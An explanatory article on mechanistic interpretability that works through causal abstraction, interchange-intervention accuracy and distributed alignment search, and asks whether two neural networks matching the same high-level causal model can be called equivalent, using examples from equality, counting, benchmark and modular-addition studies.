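# Judging two neural networks equivalent because both match one high-level causal model

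## What does it mean for a neural network to implement a high-level causal model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A network performs a long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Anyone with its weights can follow every step, but the steps explain little to a human reader. Researchers therefore often propose a short symbolic program to describe what the network computes. They test the proposal by changing numbers inside the network and checking whether the output changes as it would in the program. The program is called a high-level causal model (H for short). H is a causal abstraction of the network when interventions on the network, translated into interventions on H, have the effects that H predicts.

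Researchers also use such tests to compare networks, and sometimes conclude that two networks run the same algorithm because each matches the same H. Whether that conclusion is sound depends first on what counts as a match.

### The task and its causal model

The usual small example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is a row of four objects, x₁ to x₄. The answer is "same" if the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs, and "different" otherwise. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) count as "same", while (A, B, C, C) counts as "different". Psychologists have long used the task to test abstract reasoning. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons so far have not.

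A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. Write eq(a, b) for the function that gives 1 when a equals b and 0 when it does not. The "both equalities" model of the task is then

B₁ = eq(x₁, x₂)  B₂ = eq(x₃, x₄)  C = eq(B₁, B₂)

where C = 1 means "same". Other programs give the same answers. One could compute only B₁ as an intermediate step and do everything else at the end, or carry the identity of x₁ forward and leave all comparisons to the last step. No list of inputs and outputs can separate these programs, because all of them solve the task perfectly. Interventions can.

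An intervention replaces the mechanism of one or more variables with a constant. For instance, holding B₂ at 1 cuts it off from x₃ and x₄, and C then equals B₁. A neural network is also a causal model. Each neuron is a variable, and its mechanism is a weighted sum followed by a simple non-linear function. The same operations therefore apply to both the program and the network.

### A network small enough to read

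Geiger, Harding and Icard give a hand-built network for the task in which each object is a 0 or a 1. Its non-linear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)  h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero, and their sum is the distance between x₁ and x₂. The pair h₃ and h₄ does the same for x₃ and x₄. A second hidden layer compares the two distances and also passes them on:

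g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)  g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)  g₃ = h₁ + h₂  g₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output is y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄), where y = 0 means "same" and anything above 0 means "different". (The published weights lack the two minus signs before 0.99. The network solves the task only with them, and the larger version of it that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, construct does have them.)

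Connecting this network to H requires an alignment map, which assigns a group of neurons to each variable of H and gives a rule for reading the variable's value off those neurons. Here the map assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, whose value is 1 when the two neurons have equal values. It assigns h₃ and h₄ to B₂ with the same rule, and y to C. The four neurons of the second hidden layer are unmapped components, meaning that they are assigned to no variable and treated as irrelevant detail.

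No input makes h₁ and h₂ both equal to 1, but an experimenter could set both to 1. The reading rule would then give "equal", while the rest of the network would behave as it does for an unequal pair. The definition avoids this conflict by allowing the map to be partial, meaning it is undefined at activations that no input produces.

### One interchange intervention, done twice

Most tests of H use interchange interventions. An interchange intervention runs a model on a base input while setting one internal part to the value it takes on a second input, the source. In neural networks, this is often called activation patching.

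Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 0, 1), the source input is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the target is B₁. On the base, the symbolic model gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so C = 0 ("different"). On the source, it gives B₁ = 0 because the first pair is unequal. Putting that 0 into the base run leaves B₂ at 0, so B₁ and B₂ now agree and the output changes to C = 1 ("same").

In the network, the base input gives (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) = (0, 0, 0, 1). The second layer is then (0, 1, 0, 1) and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "different". The source input gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. Copying these two values into the base run changes the first layer to (0, 1, 0, 1). The second layer becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), and the sum inside the last ReLU is −1.98, so y = 0, which means "same". The network's output flipped as it did in H, even though its input was still the base.

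### The exact condition

The general requirement is that this agreement never fails. Let τ be the function that translates a complete state of the network into a state of H, and let ω translate an intervention on the network into an intervention on H. An alignment map determines both. H abstracts the network N exactly when, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(state of N after i) = state of H after ω(i)

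*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes this as two procedures that give the same result. One is to intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the terms of H. The other is to translate the intervention first and then run H. The results always match for the hand-built network. Its output y is above zero exactly when one pair of objects is equal and the other unequal, and that stays true when the activations for a pair come from another input.

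Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) introduced this condition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* and called it exact transformation. Their motivating cases include a gas, which can be described by the motions of its molecules or by its temperature and pressure. Their example of failure is total blood cholesterol, the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect on heart disease, so a model with the total as its only cholesterol variable cannot stand in for a model with both kinds.

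Beckers and Halpern thought exact transformation was too permissive because it let the modeller choose ω separately from τ. In their example, two models have the variables X₁ and X₂, but X₂ copies X₁ in one model and is independent of it in the other. Each model still counts as a transformation of the other if ω can map "set X₁ to 0" to "set both X₁ and X₂ to 0". They therefore derived ω from τ and defined a series of stricter relations, ending with constructive abstraction.

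Constructive abstraction divides the low-level variables into cells, one for each variable of H and one, possibly empty, for the variables the map ignores. For each variable of H, a function maps the values in its cell to a value of that variable. H is a constructive abstraction of the network if the resulting τ and ω satisfy the exact condition. The alignment above has this form. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls constructive abstraction "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion of causal abstraction, and it is the one interpretability researchers adopted.

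In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied causal abstraction to neural networks. They proposed writing down a candidate H, searching for an alignment, and checking the alignment with interchange interventions. If the network and H agree for every choice of base and source, and for every aligned variable, then H is a constructive abstraction of the network. H may be far more sparsely connected than the network, since a fully connected network can have a tree as its abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues later extended the framework to interventions that edit a mechanism instead of overwriting it, which matters when variables don't sit in separate neurons.

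### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Trained networks on realistic tasks rarely satisfy the exact condition, so researchers count how often it holds. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and H give the same output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues credit the measure to a paper on training networks to have a chosen causal structure, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). Let D be a collection of triples, each made up of a base b, a source s and a variable V of H. Write H(b; V ← s) for the output of H on b with V set to its value on s, and N(b; V ← s) for the network's output, in the vocabulary of H, after the matching swap of neurons. Then

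IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ eq( N(b; V ← s), H(b; V ← s) )

where the sum runs over all triples in D and |D| is their number. The table works this out for ten interventions on the hand-built network, under two alignments. The "pairs" alignment is the correct one. The "single neurons" alignment gives B₁ only h₁ and gives B₂ only h₃, leaving h₂ and h₄ unmapped.

| Base | Source | Variable | H | Network, pairs | Network, single neurons |
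|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,1) | (0,1,0,0) | B₁ | same | same | different ✗ |
| (1,1,0,1) | (1,0,0,0) | B₁ | same | same | same |
| (0,0,1,1) | (0,1,1,0) | B₁ | different | different | same ✗ |
| (0,0,1,1) | (1,0,1,1) | B₁ | different | different | different |
| (1,0,0,0) | (1,1,0,1) | B₁ | same | same | same |
| (0,1,0,0) | (1,1,0,1) | B₁ | same | same | different ✗ |
| (1,1,1,1) | (0,0,0,1) | B₁ | same | same | same |
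| (1,1,0,0) | (0,0,1,0) | B₂ | different | different | different |
| (1,0,1,1) | (0,0,0,1) | B₂ | same | same | different ✗ |
| (0,1,1,0) | (1,1,0,0) | B₂ | different | different | different |
| **IIA** | | | | **10/10 = 1.00** | **6/10 = 0.60** |

Both columns use the same network, which makes no mistakes on the task, and differ only in the alignment. The neuron h₁ is 0 both when the first pair is (0, 0) and when it is (0, 1), so h₁ alone doesn't determine whether the pair is equal. IIA also depends on which interventions one samples. Over all 512 combinations of base, source and variable, the single-neuron alignment matches on 352, an IIA of 0.69.

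Some rows test very little. In the seventh, base and source agree on B₁, so the swap should not change the output. When every source is identical to its base, IIA equals ordinary task accuracy. IIA is more demanding with varied sources, and a network can have perfect task accuracy and still fall short on it, according to an introduction to the method from the Stanford AI Lab. The formula compares only final outputs.

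### When variables do not sit in separate neurons

The hand-built network is unusual in keeping B₁ and B₂ in separate neurons. Training usually produces distributed representations, in which one neuron carries part of several variables and each variable extends over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "x₁ and x₂". Its first layer turns the input vector by 20 degrees:

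h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, which happens only for the input (1, 1). Suppose h₁ stands for x₁ and h₂ for x₂. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing the base value of x₁ with the source value makes both values 1, so the symbolic model outputs "true". In the network, the same swap sets h₁ to its source value of 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. Then h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is −0.26, so the network outputs "false" and the alignment fails.

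If we rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before swapping, the base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the source to the base gives (1, 1), which is h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28 in the original coordinates. The total is 0.08, which correctly gives "true". The network already had the structure, but along directions rotated from the axes of its neurons.

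Geiger, Harding and Icard call such an invertible change of coordinates a translation. H is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if some translation of the network has H as a constructive abstraction. They regard this as necessary for implementing H but do not call it sufficient, because the definition allows any invertible map, including highly non-linear ones.

### Learning the rotation

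Nobody hands the experimenter the right angle for a trained network. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds a rotation by gradient descent, the procedure of small corrective steps that also trains networks. The network and H both stay frozen, and only the rotation changes. The experimenter first picks a layer and decides how many rotated dimensions each variable of H receives. Training then repeats the following cycle:

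1. Draw a base, a source and a variable V, and use H to compute the output that should follow when V takes its source value.
2. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer, and multiply each activation vector by the current rotation matrix R.
3. In the rotated base vector, overwrite the dimensions reserved for V with those of the source.
4. Rotate back with the inverse of R and let the network finish its computation.
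5. Measure the gap between the network's output and the output from H with cross-entropy, a standard loss that is small when the network gives the wanted answer a high probability.
6. Adjust R slightly to shrink that loss.

After training, the experimenter computes IIA with the learned R. If a model has several intermediate variables, the experimenter can also use several sources at once, one for each variable.

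Gradient descent needs a continuous search space, which rotations provide and sets of neurons do not. For a layer of 32 neurons, Geiger, Wu and colleagues estimated that trying every set of 16 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. DAS took 502 seconds. Rotations are also invertible, so they lose no information, and they preserve lengths and angles, so the search cannot succeed by stretching some directions and shrinking others. The dimensions for different variables stay at right angles, so overwriting one variable leaves the coordinates of the others unchanged. Non-linear maps would also work in principle if they were invertible and differentiable, but they are harder to compute with.

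A full rotation matrix grows with the square of the vector it acts on. For all the token vectors in one layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, it would need 15.4 billion parameters. Later work therefore learns only the part that matters. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of the language model Llama, R is a tall, thin matrix with one column for each dimension of the variable's subspace. If the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, the whole swap amounts to

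new activation = base + R Rᵀ (source − base)

which replaces the component of the activation inside the subspace and keeps the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives the same motive for DAS as the original paper did: swapping individual neurons assumes that a variable lives in a particular set of them, and often it does not.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality, with random vectors as objects. The network had perfect accuracy on the task, even for objects that were not in its training data. The table gives the IIA that DAS reached for three candidate models, with 16 neurons per layer and an intervention size of 8. Each entry is the best of three runs, scored on the data used to fit the rotation.

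| Candidate model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Guessing would score 0.50, since "same" and "different" were equally common. For the "both equalities" model in the first layer, the best alignment with unrotated neurons scored 0.73, and a limited search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60. An experimenter who used only unrotated neurons would therefore have rejected a model that fits perfectly after a rotation.

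They also tested whether the subspace for the first equality held a relation or only the objects from which it could be computed. They fixed the learned rotation and trained a second one inside that subspace to find the identity of the first object. It scored 0.51, so the network had stored the relation and not the object. The result was different for a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS had found a subspace in that model for "this word entails that word" with an IIA of 1.00, but a second rotation split it almost perfectly, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98, into one part for each word. The subspace therefore contained the two words separately, even though it had passed every test as a single entailment variable.

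## How is one causal model used to compare two networks?

Under the shared-model test, two networks count as equivalent if each one, under its own alignment map, scores high enough against the same high-level model H. For example, the hand-built equality network and the larger one that Geiger and colleagues trained on the same task both reach an IIA of 1.00 against the "both equalities" model, so by this test they run the same algorithm.

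### The procedure and the argument

The test has five steps:

1. Write down a causal model H for a task that both networks perform.
2. Fit an alignment map to each network separately, usually with DAS. The two maps may use different layers and different numbers of dimensions.
3. Freeze both maps and measure each network's IIA on held-out interventions, meaning ones that played no part in the fitting.
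4. Compare each score with a threshold t.
5. Declare a match if both scores reach t.

Held-out interventions matter because an alignment map can have enough free parameters to fit its training data by chance. In *Interpretability at Scale*, for example, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) trained a rotation with 16.8 million parameters for the language model Alpaca.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) carries out the first three steps on two checkpoints of a language model, which are versions saved at different stages of training. The variable is the carry in column addition. For each checkpoint, the experimenters compared three runs of a DAS variant on a tuning set, froze one, and used it to swap the carry in new problems. The answer changed to exactly what H predicts in 1.6% of held-out cases for one checkpoint and 12.5% for the other.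 Both rates would fall below any sensible threshold, so neither checkpoint matches H. This doesn't show that the checkpoints work differently, because they could share a method that H leaves out.

Written as an argument, the test looks like this:

- Premise 1: Network A reaches an IIA of at least t against H, under an alignment map of its own.
- Premise 2: Network B reaches an IIA of at least t against H, under an alignment map of its own.
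- Premise 3: Any network that reaches t against H, under an alignment map of the permitted kind, runs the algorithm that H describes.
- Conclusion: A and B run the same algorithm.

Premises 1 and 2 are measurements, and premise 3 is an assumption about what they mean. How plausible that assumption is depends partly on how one interprets the conclusion.

### Three readings of "the same algorithm"

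The conclusion could mean any of the following:

- (a) H describes both networks.
- (b) The two networks respond alike to matched interventions on H's variables.
- (c) The two networks run the same mechanism in more detail than H records.

The two scores directly support (a), but only for the variables, inputs and interventions tested. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA compares only outputs, so it does not account for H's variables, mechanisms or causal graph.

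Reading (b) is about direct agreement, the share of matched interventions (same base, same source, same variable of H) on which the two networks give the same output. If both networks score exactly 1 on the same interventions, (b) follows for those interventions, since both networks always give H's output. At lower scores, inferring (b) requires a further assumption about which interventions each network fails on. Two networks that each fail on 10% of interventions may fail on the same ones or on different ones, and their scores are the same either way. Reading (b) also assumes that the networks accept the same inputs. The two equality networks do not, so an experimenter would first have to decide which random vectors correspond to which bits.

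Reading (c) needs a stronger premise, either that networks of this kind can implement H in only one way, or that the remaining differences don't matter for the purpose at hand. This is because the "both equalities" model compares x₁ and x₂ but doesn't specify how. The hand-built network subtracts each object from the other, but a network that looked up the pair in a stored table could also score 1.00.

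Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) acknowledge this limit in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. They compare networks with small counting programs and note that each program has infinitely many causally equivalent versions. For example, a program could add 1 to its counter and subtract it again at every step before its usual computation. They do not try to tell such versions apart.

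### Why compare through a causal model?

One reason to use a shared causal model is that the work grows more slowly as networks are added. Testing n networks against the model takes n fits, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For nine networks, that is 9 fits against 36 comparisons, and a tenth network adds one fit instead of nine comparisons. Each fit is a batch of training runs. For every causal model they considered, Wu and colleagues ran theirs at seven layers and many token positions, with three random seeds each.

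The other reason is that H makes different architectures comparable. A recurrent network updates a running state at each token, while a transformer, the architecture of current language models, keeps a separate vector for every token at every layer. It isn't obvious which parts of the two networks should correspond, but the shared-model test doesn't require matching them directly, because each network needs only a map to H.

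Comparisons within a single network don't need a high-level causal model. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers four language models and fifteen human languages. The experimenters found a syntactic structure in one language and tested whether intervening on the same structure also worked in another. They concluded that the models reuse shared mechanisms across languages, which is a claim about each model separately, not about whether the four models are alike. Two separate networks have no common coordinates, so an intervention found in one cannot be repeated as is in the other. Cross-network interchange handles this by mapping directly from one network to the other.

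*Programmable Semantic Interventions* objects that IIA, which the shared-model test uses, requires researchers to propose a specific algorithm before they have studied the network, and limits them to tasks whose algorithm they can write out in full.

### An early comparison: LSTM and BERT

In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues compared two networks in this way on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their sentences were artificial and full of quantifiers. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained from random weights. The other was BERT, which had already been trained on a large body of text.

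H was a tree in which each node computed the logical relation between two corresponding phrases and passed it upwards. The researchers tested 13 nodes one at a time, each with its own reduced version of H. DAS did not exist yet, so they tried whole activation vectors at dozens of locations. Their score was stricter than IIA. They took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and swapped activations between all pairs. They looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the answer that H predicts, and at least one swap changed the answer.

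The largest group for the relation between the object noun phrases ("bread" and "bread" above) contained 383 examples in BERT and 7 in the LSTM. Across all 13 nodes, BERT's groups covered 5.5% to 38.3% of the examples and the LSTM's covered 0.4% to 2.5%. The researchers concluded that BERT realised parts of the tree's causal structure and the LSTM did not.

So they claimed a difference between the networks rather than an equivalence, and the evidence for even that is limited. The LSTM's test accuracy was 46% and BERT's was 88.5%, so ordinary testing had already shown that they differ. The search for an alignment could also have missed a variable encoded in only some directions within a vector. Wu and colleagues warn that a failure to find an alignment may be due to the search method.

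IIA and DAS later replaced most of this method. Wu and colleagues then developed Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions to assign to each variable. It assigns each variable the rotated dimensions between two movable boundaries. The boundaries start blurred so that gradient descent can shift them, and they sharpen during training until each dimension is either fully inside or fully outside them.

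One study tested four causal models of Alpaca on a task where Alpaca had to say whether a price lay between two given amounts. Two causal models that check the price against one or both bounds reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at or above Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85. A model based on the midpoint of the range and a model that stores the range as a single unit both peaked at about 0.72. As a baseline, a random rotation gave an IIA of about 0.50 for the models that check bounds and about 0.60 for the midpoint and range models.

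Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca solves the task by implementing a causal model with two true-or-false variables, one for each bound. Inferring this implementation from a score uses premise 3. Their study compared four causal models on one network, whereas the shared-model test keeps H fixed and changes the network.

### Networks that count

Grant and colleagues varied both. They trained two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, and small two-layer transformers to read a row of 1 to 20 tokens, produce the same number of response tokens, and then stop. All the networks compared solved the task with more than 99% accuracy, so differences in ability can't explain differences in IIA, though they might for the LSTM and BERT.

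The researchers considered three programs. "Up-Down" has one counter, which rises while the network reads and falls while it responds. "Up-Up" has two counters and stops when they are equal. "Context Distributed" assigns +1 or −1 to every earlier token and adds them up again at each step, instead of keeping a running total. For each variable, the researchers fitted an orthogonal map with DAS, using 10,000 interventions, and scored the map on held-out ones. A trial counted as correct only if, after the intervention, the network got every predictable token right.

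| Network | IIA for the counter in Up-Down | IIA for a variable of another program |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.95 | 0.48 (tokens read, Up-Up) |
| LSTM | 0.99 | 0.54 (tokens read, Up-Up) |
| Transformer without position information | 0.11 | 0.88 (token value, Context Distributed) |
| Transformer with rotary position information | 0.13 | 0.80 (token value, Context Distributed) |

Grant and colleagues concluded that the GRUs and LSTMs use a solution that is causally consistent with Up-Down, which is reading (a) for two architectures. They concluded that shallow transformers, by contrast, learn very different solutions, and they had evidence beyond low scores. In the transformers with rotary position information, they replaced the latest token's whole vector after the first layer with one from another sequence. In 96% of trials, the output was the same as it would have been without the swap, so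 that vector could not have been holding the count. They also proved that a transformer needs another attention layer for every update of a running total, so a two-layer transformer cannot keep a running count to 20.

The match between the two recurrent architectures depends on the task. When the tokens in the row and the response tokens are the same type, the Up-Down counter still scores 0.96 in the LSTMs but only 0.37 in the GRUs. A more flexible linear map raises the GRU score to 0.99. Grant and colleagues did not conclude from this that these GRUs have a distinct counter variable like the one in the original task.

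### Language models on a shared benchmark

The most systematic scores for larger language models come from *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). One of its two tracks measures how well different methods locate the variables of a given causal model. Each task has one causal model, H, which the benchmark applies to several language models.

For multiple-choice questions, the high-level model H first finds the position of the right answer, from 1 to 4, and then looks up the letter at that position. Intervening on the position should have a different effect from intervening on the letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base and second in the source, and the source uses different letters. Replacing the base's position with the source's should produce the letter of the base's second option, while replacing the letter should produce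 the source's answer letter. For two-digit addition, the variable is the carry. With base 17 + 25 and source 30 + 47, the swap changes the carry from 1 to 0, so the output should change from 42 to 32.

The table gives the IIA of DAS, in per cent, at the best layer of each language model. ARC (Easy) consists of school science questions. It uses the same H as the simpler multiple-choice task, which asks about the colours of objects. The last three rows concern facts about cities.

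| Task and variable | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, position | 93 | 91 | 100 |
| Multiple choice, letter | 97 | 100 | 95 |
| ARC (Easy), position | 88 | 84 | – |
| ARC (Easy), letter | 94 | 99 | – |
| Addition, carry | 35 | 65 | – |
| Cities, continent | 85 | 83 | – |
| Cities, country | 67 | 64 | – |
| Cities, language | 70 | 70 | – |

Mueller and colleagues use these scores to rank methods. They see strong evidence that H is a faithful abstraction in the multiple-choice tasks, but do not claim that the language models are equivalent. A reader who applied the shared-model test with a 90% threshold would judge all three equivalent on the colour questions. On ARC (Easy), with the same H, Gemma and Llama would both fail on the position variable.

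The scores are even less informative about reading (b). For each language model separately, the benchmark leaves out every example on which the model gets the base or a source wrong. Gemma answers 65% of the addition problems correctly and Llama 96%, so their carry scores come from different sets of problems. Measuring direct agreement would require comparing the two models' outputs case by case on the examples that both get right.

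The gap on the carry variable is also hard to interpret. Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma's result as chance level and Llama's as a faint sign of success. They suggest the results differ because only Llama's tokenizer encodes a multi-digit number as a single token. Both models may lack a carry variable, or they may have one in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer scores on the same benchmark, from a competition in which one team entered two non-linear extensions of DAS. Llama's best score for the country of a city rose from 64% to 79%, although only the alignment map had changed. There is no matching new score for Gemma on this task, so the gap between Llama's 79% and Gemma's 67% could reflect the methods as much as the networks. Arad and colleagues don't claim that any models are equivalent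 either. They warn that a very flexible map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, and they call for more controls.

### A claim about nine language models

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) come closer to claiming a shared algorithm in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They studied how language models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading a list of people and foods. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, against the same three candidate mechanisms. A positional mechanism retrieves the answer using the relevant pair's place in the list. A lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to look up its partner. A reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer.

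The researchers chose inputs so that each mechanism predicts a different answer. In one example, the base list pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is about Tim. In the source, Ann comes second and has pie, and the question is about Ann. After the swap, the positional mechanism predicts jam, the second food in the base; the lexical mechanism predicts ale, Ann's food in the base; and the reflexive mechanism predicts pie, Ann's food in the source. These experiments needed no learned rotation because they swapped the whole vector for the last token, at a layer the researchers chose for each model.

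In lists of 20 pairs or larger groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the smallest Gemma model's behaviour, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this mixture as consistent across all three model families and across model sizes, which is a claim that the models share a mechanism at the causal model's level of detail. They also report 95% agreement between a causal model that combines all three mechanisms and the language models' behaviour. This figure measures how similar the next-token probabilities are, whereas IIA measures how often the final answers coincide. They tested all nine models on two of the tasks, and one Gemma and one Qwen model on all ten.

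## Does an exact match to the same model make two networks equivalent?

If two networks each score exactly 1 against H on every combination of base, source and variable, then they respond alike to matched interventions, as reading (b) says. It does not follow that their mechanisms match at a finer level of detail than H, as reading (c) requires, because abstraction discards that detail.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call constructive abstraction a "lossy" transformation and break it into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Abstracting the hand-built equality network to the "both equalities" model uses all three. It drops the second hidden layer, merges h₁ and h₂ into B₁, and merges the value pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "unequal". Two networks can differ in any of these details and still match the same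 H exactly.

### A model that every correct network matches

The extreme case is a model that keeps only the inputs and the output. For hierarchical equality, this model computes C directly from x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, without B₁ or B₂. Only the inputs are left to swap, and swapping an input is the same as running the network on a different input. IIA then equals task accuracy, so every network that solves the task scores 1 and any two such networks count as equivalent. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat ordinary behavioural testing as this kind of abstraction, with H as a chain of two variables.

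The five steps of the shared-model test allow such a match, even though nobody would offer it as evidence of a shared algorithm. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* treats an abstraction as always relative to a set of queries, which are the questions on which the two models must agree. The most basic query is what the output is for a given input. Each intermediate variable in H adds queries, and a match is more informative when it covers more of them.

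### Refining the model

Two refinements of the input-output model are "left equality", which has B₁ as its only intermediate variable, and "both equalities", which has B₁ and B₂. To see what each one adds, consider four small networks that solve the task perfectly for objects that are 0 or 1:

- The pairs network is the hand-built one, which compares each pair separately.
- The table network has eight detectors, one for each of the eight inputs whose answer is "different". A detector adds xᵢ wherever its pattern has a 1 and 1 − xᵢ wherever it has a 0, subtracts 3 and applies ReLU. It gives 1 on its own input and 0 on the others. The output is the sum of the detectors, and anything above 0 means "different".
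- The left-first network computes h₁ and h₂ as the pairs network does. It then feeds their sum, together with x₃ and x₄ taken directly from the input, to four detectors of the same kind, which subtract 2 instead of 3.
- The copying network is the table network with an extra layer in front of the detectors, which only copies the four inputs.

The table shows which models each network matches exactly, under the best choice of hidden neurons.

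| Network | Input and output only | Left equality | Both equalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | yes | yes | yes |
| Left-first | yes | yes | no |
| Table | yes | no | no |
| Copying | yes | yes | yes |

Unlike the other three networks, the table network does not exactly match the left-equality model. After a swap among its detectors, the sum that decides the output has one part that depends on the base and one that depends on the source. H requires this sum to be above zero only when the source's B₁ differs from the base's second equality. No sum can meet this requirement, because the two "different" cases would have to add up to more than zero and the two "same" cases to zero or less, but both totals consist of the same four parts. Rotating the detectors first doesn't help, because the output still depends on a sum of a base part and a source part.

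The left-first network fails "both equalities" for the same reason. Its detectors are the only hidden neurons that depend on x₃ and x₄, so B₂ would have to be among them.

The copying network, however, matches the causal model in every case. Its alignment map assigns the copies of x₁ and x₂ to B₁ and reads them as 1 when they are equal. Swapping both copies gives the detectors the source's first pair and the base's second pair, and they look up the right answer. Yet no neuron in this network represents whether a pair is equal, because the comparison is part of the alignment map's reading rule.

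The second refinement is also limited in which networks it can separate. If a network has no connections that skip a layer, and part of one layer passes every test for B₁, then the rest of that layer passes every test for B₂. This is because putting the source's "rest" into the base run produces the same activations as putting the base's B₁ into the source run. The left-first network is an exception only because x₃ and x₄ bypass its first layer.

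To distinguish the pairs network from the copying network, H needs a different refinement, such as a variable for the identity of x₁. The copying network has a neuron for this variable, but the pairs network doesn't, since h₁ and h₂ are both 0 whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1). Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the same distinction with the second rotation, which they trained inside the subspace for the first equality. One can keep refining H this way until it is as detailed as the network itself, but by then almost no two networks match.

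### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is the best-known case in which researchers disagree about where to stop refining. It means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59 and reported that the networks learned two different algorithms.

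Both algorithms place each number on a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which gives a point on the circle that depends only on the sum. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. With w for the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a candidate answer c are

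clock: cos(w(a + b − c))  pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the correct answer, but the pizza score has an extra factor that depends on the distance between a and b. The table shows this on a 12-hour clock for four pairs that add up to 8.

| Pair | Clock: angle of the sum | Pizza: midpoint | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 240° | 120°, on the circle | 1 |
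| (10, 10) | 240° | 300°, on the circle | 1 |
| (2, 6) | 240° | 120°, halfway to the centre | 0.5 |
| (1, 7) | 240° | the centre | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers lie opposite each other, so a pizza network with one circle cannot determine the answer. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues cut one pizza network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

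A coarse H fits both algorithms if it puts both inputs on circles, combines them and picks the sum. A finer H with a variable for the combined point distinguishes them. IIA could still miss the difference if it records only the highest-scoring answer, because multiplying every score on a circle by the same positive factor doesn't change which answer scores highest.

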